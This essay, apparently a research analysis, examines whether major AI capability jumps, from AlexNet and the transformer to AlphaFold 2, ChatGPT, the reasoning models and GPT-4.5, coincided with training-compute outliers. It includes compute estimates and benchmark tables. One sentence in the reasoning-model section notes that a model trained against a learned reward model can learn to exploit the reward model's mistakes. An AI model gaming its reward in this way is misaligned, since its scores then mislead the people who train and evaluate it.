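MT-NLG used far more training compute than ordinary research models, but it was almost exactly on the trend for the largest models. Even the higher, hardware-based estimate puts it at only about twice that trend. The line through GPT-3 is a stricter standard, partly because GPT-3 was unusually large for a language model, and it depends on a later growth rate that nobody could have known in 2021.

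If the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every ten months, new records are expected regularly, so a record is weak evidence of an outlier. MT-NLG was roughly on trend but used its compute inefficiently, while Chinchilla got better results from a run below the same trend. MT-NLG is therefore not a good example of an extreme compute outlier that disappointed.

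## AlexNet, the transformer and AlphaFold 2

Chinchilla beat Gopher by using about the same compute more efficiently. Three other famous advances also came from training runs that few people remember for their size: the image classifier AlexNet in 2012, the transformer architecture in 2017 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 in 2020.

One of the trend lines that Sevilla and colleagues fitted covers all three. It follows regular-scale models from 4e16 FLOP in September 2012, when AlexNet appeared, to 2e22 in February 2022. That is 0.605 orders of magnitude a year, so t years after AlexNet the trend value is

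4e16 × 10^(0.605 × t) FLOP

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Trend value (FLOP) | Multiple of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7e17 | 4e16 | 12 |
| Transformer, larger version | June 2017 | 7.4e18 or 2.3e19 | 3.0e19 | 0.2 or 0.8 |
| AlphaFold 2 | mid-2020 | about 2.1e21 | 2.0e21 | 1.1 |

Only AlexNet is clearly above the line, and its position is less remarkable than it looks because models scatter widely around the line. The date accounts for 69% of the variation in log compute. If the models were spread evenly over the period, they would typically differ from the line by a factor of about 13. If the scatter were also normally distributed, about one regular-scale model in six would be at least as far above the line as AlexNet.

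### AlexNet and the start of deep learning

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which tested programs on labelling photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which draws on Epoch AI's data, puts its training compute at 470 petaFLOP, or 4.7e17 FLOP. How unusual that was for 2012 depends on which models define the trend:

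| Models in the fit | Trend value in September 2012 (FLOP) | AlexNet as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| All models, September 2012 to February 2022 | 8e16 | 6 |
| Regular-scale models, September 2012 to February 2022 | 4e16 | 12 |
| All models, September 2012 to December 2017 | 1e16 | 47 |
| All models, 1952 to 2011, extended by nine months | 4e15 | 115 |

An observer in 2012 could have known only the last of these trends, and AlexNet was an extreme outlier relative to it. But about half of its gap from that trend, on a log scale, is due to the faster growth in training compute that came with deep learning.

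This acceleration seems to have started before AlexNet. A trend line fitted to models up to 2009 and extended to the end of 2011 reaches about 4e14 FLOP. When Sevilla and colleagues included seven models from 2010 and 2011, the line ended at 3e15 FLOP, about seven times as high.

They found no noticeable discontinuity in compute at the start of deep learning, and their results barely change if the new era begins in 2010 or 2012. The doubling time for regular-scale models is 5.6 months in one case and 5.7 in the other. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* similarly found that model size grew fairly steadily through 2011 and 2012, though the data are thin. These findings are consistent with AlexNet being 12 times above trend, because a discontinuity would be a lasting step up for models in general, whereas the trend took about 20 months to reach AlexNet's compute.

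Sevilla and colleagues also argue that earlier systems already had AlexNet's main features. Some models from the early 2000s were at least as large, and by 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues had networks with up to nine hidden layers, compared with AlexNet's eight. Researchers had trained convolutional networks, the type AlexNet used, on GPUs since at least 2006. Neural networks had also already achieved large improvements over previous methods on handwritten digits, traffic signs and a language task based on the *Wall Street Journal*. In speech recognition, the leading laboratories had largely accepted deep learning before the ImageNet result.

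This is a good argument against dating the start of deep learning to AlexNet, but a weaker one against calling AlexNet a capability jump. Recognising a thousand kinds of object in ordinary photographs is much harder than reading digits, and an 11-point lead over the runner-up is large. AlexNet is best classed as a jump that coincided with a moderate compute outlier. Someone tracking only compute in 2012 would have had reason to notice AlexNet, but would already have seen two years of unusually large models.

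### The transformer's results in 2017

Most leading translation systems before 2017 were recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a GPU that could do thousands of calculations at once spends much of its time waiting. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. Their transformer turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value, and then works as follows:

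1. Multiply a token's query by the key of every token in the sentence, which gives a score for how relevant each one is.
2. Divide the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key. Without this, long keys would produce very large scores and training would stall.
3. Turn the scores into weights that add up to one, using a function called softmax.
4. Add up the values of all the tokens in proportion to those weights.

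In matrix form, for all tokens at once, this is

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A transformer layer directly connects any two words in a sentence, however far apart. Unlike in a recurrent layer, the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the length of the sentence, but the total computation grows with the square of that length. For typical sentences, a transformer layer still needs fewer operations than a recurrent one.

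Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on two standard translation tasks. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models.

| System | English–German BLEU | Compute (FLOP) | English–French BLEU | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3e19 | 39.9 | 1.4e20 |
| ConvS2S, convolutional | 25.2 | 9.6e18 | 40.5 | 1.5e20 |
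| MoE, mixture of experts | 26.0 | 2.0e19 | 40.6 | 1.2e20 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7e19 | 41.3 | 1.2e21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3e18 | 38.1 | 3.3e18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3e19 | 41.8 | 2.3e19 |

On English–German translation, the base transformer beat the best earlier single model with about a sixth of the compute. Rahman, Guo and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language modelling performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If translation improved at a similar pace, a sixfold reduction equals nearly two years of progress.

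The results were less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests. On English–German, the big transformer used about as much compute as GNMT and over twice as much as the single ConvS2S model. On English–French, the base version scored lower than every listed rival. The most impressive result was also on English–French, where the big model beat the best ensemble with about a fiftieth of the compute.

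The big transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs. The paper's figure of 2.3e19 FLOP implies that each GPU averaged 9.5 trillion operations per second, which is close to its peak speed. Stanford HAI gives 7.4e18, about a third as much, probably because Epoch allowed for more realistic utilisation. By either figure, the transformer was at or below the trend for regular-scale models and at least 700 times below the trend for the largest ones.

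### When the transformer became a jump

An improvement of two BLEU points was good, but machine translation regularly produced gains of that size. The six earlier English–German systems in the paper's comparison span 2.6 points. Specialists accepted fairly quickly that the transformer was the best translation model, and by 2018 OpenAI was listing the paper among important results that had used modest compute.

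Researchers took longer to treat the transformer as a replacement for other architectures. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which introduced a standard set of tests for AI training speed, included both the transformer and GNMT. Despite its lower accuracy, GNMT was included to represent recurrent networks, which were still used for many other tasks.

The 2017 experiments could not have shown how much the transformer would matter. Its main practical advantage is that it makes good use of many chips at once, which matters far more for a very large training run than for 3.5 days on one machine. GPT-3, also a transformer, used about 14,000 times as much compute. The original paper's only evidence of generality was that the model also did well at parsing English sentences.

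This makes the transformer hard to date as a capability jump. In June 2017 it was a moderate improvement on ordinary compute, and under a strict reading of "recognised at the time" it may not count as a jump at all. Its importance became obvious later, from models such as GPT-3, several of which were compute outliers. If the jump is dated to that point, part of the credit for an idea that needed only ordinary compute goes to models that used far more. A study that dates jumps by when they were recognised will therefore overstate how closely they coincide with compute outliers, at least for advances in architecture.

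Someone watching only compute in 2017 would have missed the transformer completely. AlphaGo Master had appeared in January, and AlphaGo Zero followed in October.

### AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Working out that shape in the laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have tried for decades to predict it from the amino acid sequence. Every two years they test their methods in a contest called CASP. Entrants predict shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers.

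DeepMind's first AlphaFold won CASP13 in 2018. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, its summed z-score on the hardest category of proteins was 52.8, and the runner-up's was 36.6. A z-score measures how far a prediction was above the average entrant's.

The lead was much larger at CASP14 in 2020. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, report these median errors in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre:

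| Part of the structure | AlphaFold 2 | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone of the chain | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| All atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |

AlphaFold 2 typically placed the backbone to within the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 Å. The measure leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each chain, which makes every entrant's predictions look more accurate.

These z-scores can't be compared directly between the two contests because they depend on who else entered that year. But *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* describes slow improvement from the mid-1990s until 2016, significant gains in 2018 and especially large ones in 2020. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* calls AlphaFold 2's accuracy unprecedented. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.88 over 96 targets on GDT, a measure of how much of the chain lands close to its true position, where 1 is perfect.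 AlphaFold 2 is among the clearest capability jumps in the record, whether judged by scores or by reactions.

### AlphaFold 2's training compute

Jumper and colleagues trained the model on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* has the figures needed to turn this into FLOP: a TPU v3 board performs at most 420 trillion operations per second, and a typical run achieves about a third of that. A board has eight cores, so 128 cores make 16 boards, and the total is

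16 × 420e12 × 0.33 × 11 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1e21 FLOP

(Lyzhov counted four cores to a board, which would double the result.)

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in the same month that CASP14 began, used about 150 times as much training compute as AlphaFold 2. The 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 used about as much as AlphaFold 2 but could hardly add two-digit numbers.

The figure for AlphaFold 2 covers only one of DeepMind's six training runs. DeepMind trained an initial model, used it to predict about 356,000 structures as extra training data, and then trained five final models. If each run used the same amount of compute and each prediction took about a minute on a GPU, the total would be roughly 1.3e22 FLOP. That is seven times the regular-scale trend, which is within the ordinary scatter, and less than a twentieth of GPT-3's compute.

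Comparing AlphaFold 2 only with other biology models would be fairer, but Epoch's coverage of them before 2020 is poor. The closest substitute is the group of miscellaneous smaller fields in the 2022 dataset. Extrapolating that group's trend back from early 2022 gives about 9e20 FLOP for mid-2020, so AlphaFold 2's training compute was a little over twice the trend value.

### Where AlphaFold 2's accuracy came from

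Jumper and colleagues removed components of AlphaFold 2 in turn and measured how much accuracy it lost on 87 parts of proteins from CASP14 and 2,261 other protein chains. They concluded that many different mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. The most likely main contributors are the architecture, the evolutionary data and a technique called self-distillation.

The first AlphaFold predicted distances between amino acids, and a separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 outputs the positions of the atoms directly, so training can improve the whole process at once. Its central component, the Evoformer, keeps a table of related protein sequences and a table of pairs of amino acids. It repeatedly uses each table to update the other. Updates to the pair table also consider three amino acids at a time, because the distances between them must be able to form a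 triangle. The network then feeds its output back into itself several times, which Jumper and colleagues say improved accuracy markedly for little extra training time.

If two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other. AlphaFold 2 can therefore learn about a protein's shape from related sequences in other organisms. Two of its databases, BFD and MGnify, contain sequences collected from environments such as soil and seawater. Removing BFD lowered the mean CASP14 score by 0.4 points (on a GDT scale of 0 to 100), removing MGnify lowered it by 0.7, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. The databases overlap, so either one can mostly replace the other. Most proteins were barely affected, but a few lost more than 20 points. Accuracy drops sharply when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences.

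DeepMind trained the final AlphaFold 2 models by self-distillation, using a mixture of 75% predicted structures and 25% experimental ones. It kept only the initial model's confident predictions, and made the task harder by showing the new models less of the evolutionary data. Jumper and colleagues say this improved accuracy considerably, though the architecture could reach high accuracy from experimental structures alone.

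The architecture probably explains most of AlphaFold 2's lead over other entrants. Several rival teams also used BFD, so access to that database can't account for the gap. Later work also supports this explanation. After DeepMind presented its results, another group tried network designs based on related ideas. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reported that group's accuracy as approaching AlphaFold 2's.

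AlphaFold 2's architecture draws partly on the transformer, since its Evoformer uses several forms of attention. The system also depended on decades of laboratory work that compute figures don't include. Experimenters had by then determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, and without those the model would have had little to train on.

Very large training runs in biology came later. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found that compute for models trained on biological sequences grew by a factor of 8 to 10 a year over about six years. The largest it lists, the 2023 protein language model xTrimoPGLM-100B, used about 6e23 FLOP, nearly 300 times as much as AlphaFold 2's final run. Someone looking for breakthroughs in biology by compute alone would have chosen xTrimoPGLM-100B over AlphaFold 2.

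## ChatGPT and the first reasoning models, 2022 to 2025

The gains from the transformer and AlphaFold 2 came mostly from better architectures. From 2022, language-model developers also achieved large gains with ordinary amounts of compute by training their pretrained models a little further, first to follow instructions and later to reason at length.

### Training from human feedback

GPT-3 learned to continue text, and a likely continuation is often not what the user wants. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced further story assignments instead of a story. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI corrected this in a set of models called InstructGPT. The method has three steps:

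1. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this.
2. Contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings. This took another 33,000 prompts.
3. The language model answers 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

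The reward model gives each answer a number r, and training fits these numbers to the rankings through

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

so a lead of 2 points means that people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The third step needs no human labels, because the reward model stands in for the contractors.

OpenAI tested the resulting models on prompts from its customers. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, which had used about 130 times as much pretraining compute.

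The tuning itself was cheap. Ouyang and colleagues give compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64e19 FLOP:

| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 3.1e23 | 100% |
| Imitating the written answers | 4.9 | 4.2e20 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, final version | 60 | 5.2e21 | 1.6% |

An extra 1.6% is invisible in a historical database, where even the best estimates have an error band of a factor of 3.

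It's less clear that InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3. When GPT-3's prompt included solved examples, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%, so careful prompting could recover a good part of the difference. Ouyang and colleagues also say that GPT-3 could already do tasks such as answering questions about code, though less reliably. Tuning lowered scores on several public benchmarks. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the last step reversed most of these losses, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 in translation and on two reading tests.

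InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the preference results depend on the judgments of about 40 contractors, who agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and on the requests that OpenAI's customers happened to make. InstructGPT is best described as a jump in usefulness, since the 1.3-billion-parameter version surely stored less knowledge than GPT-3.

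### ChatGPT's jump in public use

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website. It had a million users within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

OpenAI finished training GPT-3.5, the model underlying ChatGPT, in early 2022. Epoch AI dates its capability score for GPT-3.5 to March of that year, eight months before ChatGPT launched. ChatGPT added more training from human feedback, this time for conversation, and a chat window that anyone could use.

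GPT-3.5 wasn't ahead of the field on standard tests either. It scored 70.0% on MMLU, 2.4 points above Chinchilla but below the 75.2% Google had reported for a fine-tuned PaLM in October 2022. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that the techniques behind ChatGPT were not particularly innovative. Most of ChatGPT's new users had never tried GPT-3, let alone PaLM, which Google had not opened to the public, so they were surprised by several years of progress at once.

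GPT-3.5 scored far above GPT-3, which got 43.9% on MMLU. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-3.5's training compute, so we can't say how much of that gain came from pretraining. The jump in November 2022, though, was in public use, so a study that used the public reaction to date the capability jump would place it at least eight months too late.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

A reward model only imitates human judgement, and a language model trained heavily against it can learn to exploit its mistakes. Mathematics and programming offer a more reliable reward, because a program can check whether an answer is right. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering. It previewed o1 in September 2024 and its successor, o3, in December 2024, then released o3 in April 2025.

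OpenAI published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek published many more in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model built on its language model DeepSeek-V3. Its training loop works roughly like this:

1. Give the model a problem with a known answer, or a programming task with tests, and let it write a group of attempts.
2. Check each attempt automatically and give it a reward r, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
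3. Compare each reward with the rest of the group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Adjust the parameters so that the text of attempts with a positive A becomes more likely and the text of the others less likely.

Suppose the model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method can therefore make rare successes common, but only if the pretrained model already succeeds occasionally.

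DeepSeek first applied this loop directly to the pretrained V3, without any demonstrations of reasoning. During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 16% to over 70% on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. Its answers also grew much longer, because longer reasoning led to more correct answers. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added some written examples of reasoning, partly to make the model's reasoning readable.

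The table compares the reasoning models with conventional models from the same companies, using scores that OpenAI and DeepSeek reported. Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates competitors much as chess does.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 808 |
| o1, September 2024 | 74 | 1,673 |
| o3, December 2024 preview | 97 | 2,727 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 1,134 |
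| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 2,029 |

These gains are very large for a single step. On Codeforces, GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors, and o1 did better than 89%. R1 roughly matched o1, so it wasn't a jump over the best existing model, but it showed that another company could reproduce the gains, and its developer explained how.

Mathematics and coding are the most favourable tests for this kind of training, but progress also sped up on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, a change that roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. The fitted date is a few months too early for o1, but a break in such a short series is hard to date precisely.

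The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist split the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, and found that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025. This supports reinforcement learning as the cause, because OpenAI was the first to use it at scale for reasoning. A general surge in hardware or data would probably have accelerated progress at both companies.

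### How much compute the reasoning training used

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.79 million GPU-hours and that the additional work for R1, including R1-Zero, took about 147,000, an increase of about 5%. The increase in operations may be smaller, because generating attempts one token at a time uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does. The figures don't include earlier experiments.

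For OpenAI, there are only estimates. In an analysis of the company's spending, Epoch AI assumed that training each early o-series model took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training its base model, presumably GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini. The range is wide because Epoch had little information. When OpenAI released o3, it said it had increased the training compute for reinforcement learning by another order of magnitude, so o3 was probably nearer the top of the range than o1.

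Even the upper end, 30%, adds little to the total. Epoch puts GPT-4o between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP, so a reasoning model based on it would have used at most 6.5e25. The line through GPT-3 that grows fivefold a year reaches about 4.3e26 by December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1, so o1 used at most a sixth of the compute on that frontier trend. It used between one and eight times the compute on the slower large-scale trend from the 2022 dataset, and nearly all of that came from GPT-4o's pretraining.

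Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold reduction equals about 17 months of growth. The estimate comes from limited data and varies a lot between benchmarks, so it is best read as a sign that the reduction was large.

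### Models with nearly equal pretraining loss

Benchmark gains alone can't separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining, because a developer may improve both between releases. In late 2026 the two leading American companies published data that help separate them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, responded with Anthropic's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

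Kaplan set the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. These are the values that the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
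| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same figures with slightly different rounding. The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only comparisons within each company are meaningful. The 0.279 figure doesn't mean that Claude was better at prediction than GPT-4o.

Between GPT-4o and o3, the AECI rose by 22 points while the loss fell by 0.002. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a difference forty times as large. If Epoch is right that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, the two models' losses match because they share a pretrained model. The comparison would then be close to a controlled experiment, and whatever raised the score from 127 to 142.5 would have happened after pretraining.

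The Claude results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 2.9 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, too small a gain to count as a jump given how imprecise such scores are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering, gained another 7.6. OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 (0.876) but also a lower AECI score (137).

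This is the clearest evidence in the record that capability can jump with almost no change in pretraining, but it has two weaknesses. Kaplan was arguing against a proposal by Pachocki to limit AI development by pretraining loss, and so had a reason to stress cases where loss is a misleading measure. Most of the AECI's benchmarks are internal to Anthropic, and if they are weighted towards coding and technical problems, they will favour models trained on checkable tasks. Neither weakness could plausibly explain a 22-point rise, especially since Epoch's separately built index also rose faster when reasoning models arrived.

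A more important limitation is that o1 and o3 also use more computation than GPT-4o to answer test questions. The comparison separates the effect of pretraining from the effects of everything that came later, but it doesn't show how much of the later gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from the extra computation during the test.

The pattern lasted well beyond these models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that the company's progress came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5.2 scores 152. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which might distort comparisons of loss before and after the switch. This shouldn't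 affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, which use the same tokenizer. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026.

### Pretraining's share of the credit

Pachocki thinks post-training mostly harnesses intelligence the model already gained in pretraining. On this view, GPT-4o already had much of o1's ability, and reinforcement learning made it usable. According to 杨, Pachocki explained that a loss of around 0.91, GPT-4's level, made effective chains of thought possible and so led to the o-series.

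The training loop gives this view some support, since a model can't learn from a problem it never solves. The view also fits Kaplan's conclusion, as Faisal reports it, that loss sets a lower bound but no upper bound on what a model can do. A certain level of pretraining may have been necessary for o1, but it wasn't sufficient, because GPT-4 had reached that level in March 2023 and the first reasoning model came 18 months later. Compute outliers might matter in such cases by making a later jump possible, an effect that a study would miss if it only compared each model's compute with that model's own reception.

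Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It predicts each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. Scores of the best public-weight reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss.

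That half excludes the first jump to reasoning, because all 19 models were already reasoning models. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which helps to answer the objection that OpenAI's chart relies on code alone. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models. It also supports only limited conclusions, because there are just 19 data points and the developers copied one another's methods.

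### Compute that the records miss

Training-compute records leave out everything a model computes after its release. The amount per question used to be small and fairly constant, so the omission mattered little. Reasoning models changed that. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, a direct answer and an answer with long working cost

500 tokens: 2 × 37e9 × 500 ≈ 3.7e13 FLOP

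10,000 tokens: 2 × 37e9 × 10,000 ≈ 7.4e14 FLOP

The second costs twenty times as much and is far more likely to be right on a hard problem, but the same model produced both, and the database lists that model once.

In OpenAI's tests, o1 scored 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and picking the best of 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. o1's training compute was the same in all three tests. A capability score therefore depends on both the model and the compute used to run it, and some of the apparent gain between two models may come from running the newer one with more compute.

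Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion running its models in 2024, nearly four times the cost of its final training runs that year. Most of the $1.8 billion probably went to ordinary chat, since o1 only became available in September.

The records include post-training compute in principle, but for a long time it was too small to affect the total much. Epoch estimates that until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units and post-training takes 1. A tenfold increase in post-training raises the total from 101 to 110, which is well within the error of any estimate for a closed model. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 200. Further growth in post-training shows up almost fully in the total only after that point.

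So o1 and o3 could be jumps without being compute outliers, even though OpenAI had increased one kind of compute very quickly. Anyone tracking the growth of reinforcement-learning compute separately might have predicted them, but developers rarely published those figures. Some specialists noticed the shift early. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued in January that the basis for laws tied to the scale of pretraining was weakening as companies turned to reasoning at the time of use.

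Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, if post-training had started at 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024, it would have equaled pretraining by May 2025. In September 2025 Epoch still described parity as coming soon, so the real growth was probably slower or the starting share lower. Epoch expected the rapid growth to end within about a year and total training compute to start rising again, because by then tripling post-training would nearly triple the total.

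Totals have stayed lower than that might suggest, at least at one company. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 1e26 FLOP, in many cases much less. 1e26 FLOP is under five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which was released nearly four years earlier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. A reply in the same thread points out that the largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

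## GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025

While reasoning models were improving quickly on little extra training, some companies were still relying on size to improve their models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, xAI's Grok 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth are the usual examples of very large models that disappointed, but they did so for different reasons, and Behemoth's training run wasn't especially large.

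### GPT-4.5's training run

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and described it as its largest model yet. It declined to disclose the model's size or training compute, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025). Epoch AI therefore relied partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona to estimate that training used 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024.

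An H100 can perform about 1e15 operations per second at its peak. Taking the middle of each range and assuming 35% utilisation, the total is

63,000 × 122 days × 86,400 seconds × 1e15 × 0.35 ≈ 2.3e26 FLOP

Combining the low ends of the two ranges gives 1.1e26, and combining the high ends gives 5.0e26. Epoch's table of notable models lists 2.1e26, which falls between these and is ten times its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch's other figure, 6.4e25, looks too low because it would require the smallest cluster, the shortest run and a utilisation of only 21%.

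OpenAI's remarks also point to a factor of ten. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the company was "aiming for another 10x jump". No single cluster had enough compute for that, so OpenAI trained the model across several. In the system card, however, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x". Read literally, this means that OpenAI got ten times as much out of each FLOP. Combined with ten times the FLOP, that would have raised effective compute a hundredfold. But OpenAI may just have meant that the run was ten times larger.

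### Test results, price and reception

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model. These are the scores in percent:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| MMMLU, exam questions in many languages | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| GPQA, advanced science questions | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
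| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, freelance programming jobs | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and by a wide margin on factual knowledge. But o3-mini scored 50 points higher than GPT-4.5 in mathematics. A small model can solve a mathematics problem by reasoning, but reasoning can't supply facts that the model never stored.

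OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the type of request. InstructGPT had won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3 after training that used 1.6% more compute. The two tests used different people and prompts, but GPT-4.5's smaller margin helps explain why many users didn't find it remarkable.

In the system card, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" and reported that it did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most tests of dangerous capabilities. METR, an independent evaluator, put GPT-4.5's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, at about 30 minutes. In *On GPT-4.5*, a review at the time, Mowshowitz objected to the phrase "not a frontier model" because OpenAI had said during the launch that the model was at the frontier of unsupervised learning, its term for pretraining. Both descriptions seem accurate, since GPT-4.5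 was at the frontier of pretraining but behind the frontier in capabilities.

GPT-4.5 was also expensive. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, lists a price of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $15 and $60 for o1 and $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. OpenAI said at launch that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in its API, the service through which developers use its models. In April 2025 it announced that the cheaper GPT-4.1 would replace GPT-4.5 in the API, and it withdrew GPT-4.5 that July.

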